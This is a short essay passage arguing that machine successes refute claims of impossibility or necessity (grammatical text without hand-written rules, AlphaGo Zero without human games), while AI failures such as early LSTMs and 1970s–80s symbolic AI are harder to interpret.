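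A machine's success at a task is also poor evidence that it works as people do. A language model that learned from 100,000 times as many words as a child shows one way to acquire fluent language, but the difference in data is a reason to think children learn differently.

One working example is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible or necessary. Statistical models write grammatical English, so writing grammatically does not require hand-written rules. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games and played better than any person, so expert play does not require human teaching. These conclusions hold whether or not the machines think as people do.

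Failures need more care to interpret, because rival designs rarely had the same resources. The LSTM looked like a dead end until researchers redesigned it and trained it on a large scale. The failures of symbolic AI in the 1970s and 1980s show that people could not write enough good rules by hand. We still don't know whether a mind can work by rules, because nobody has used 10²⁶ operations on a system that builds and revises explicit rules.
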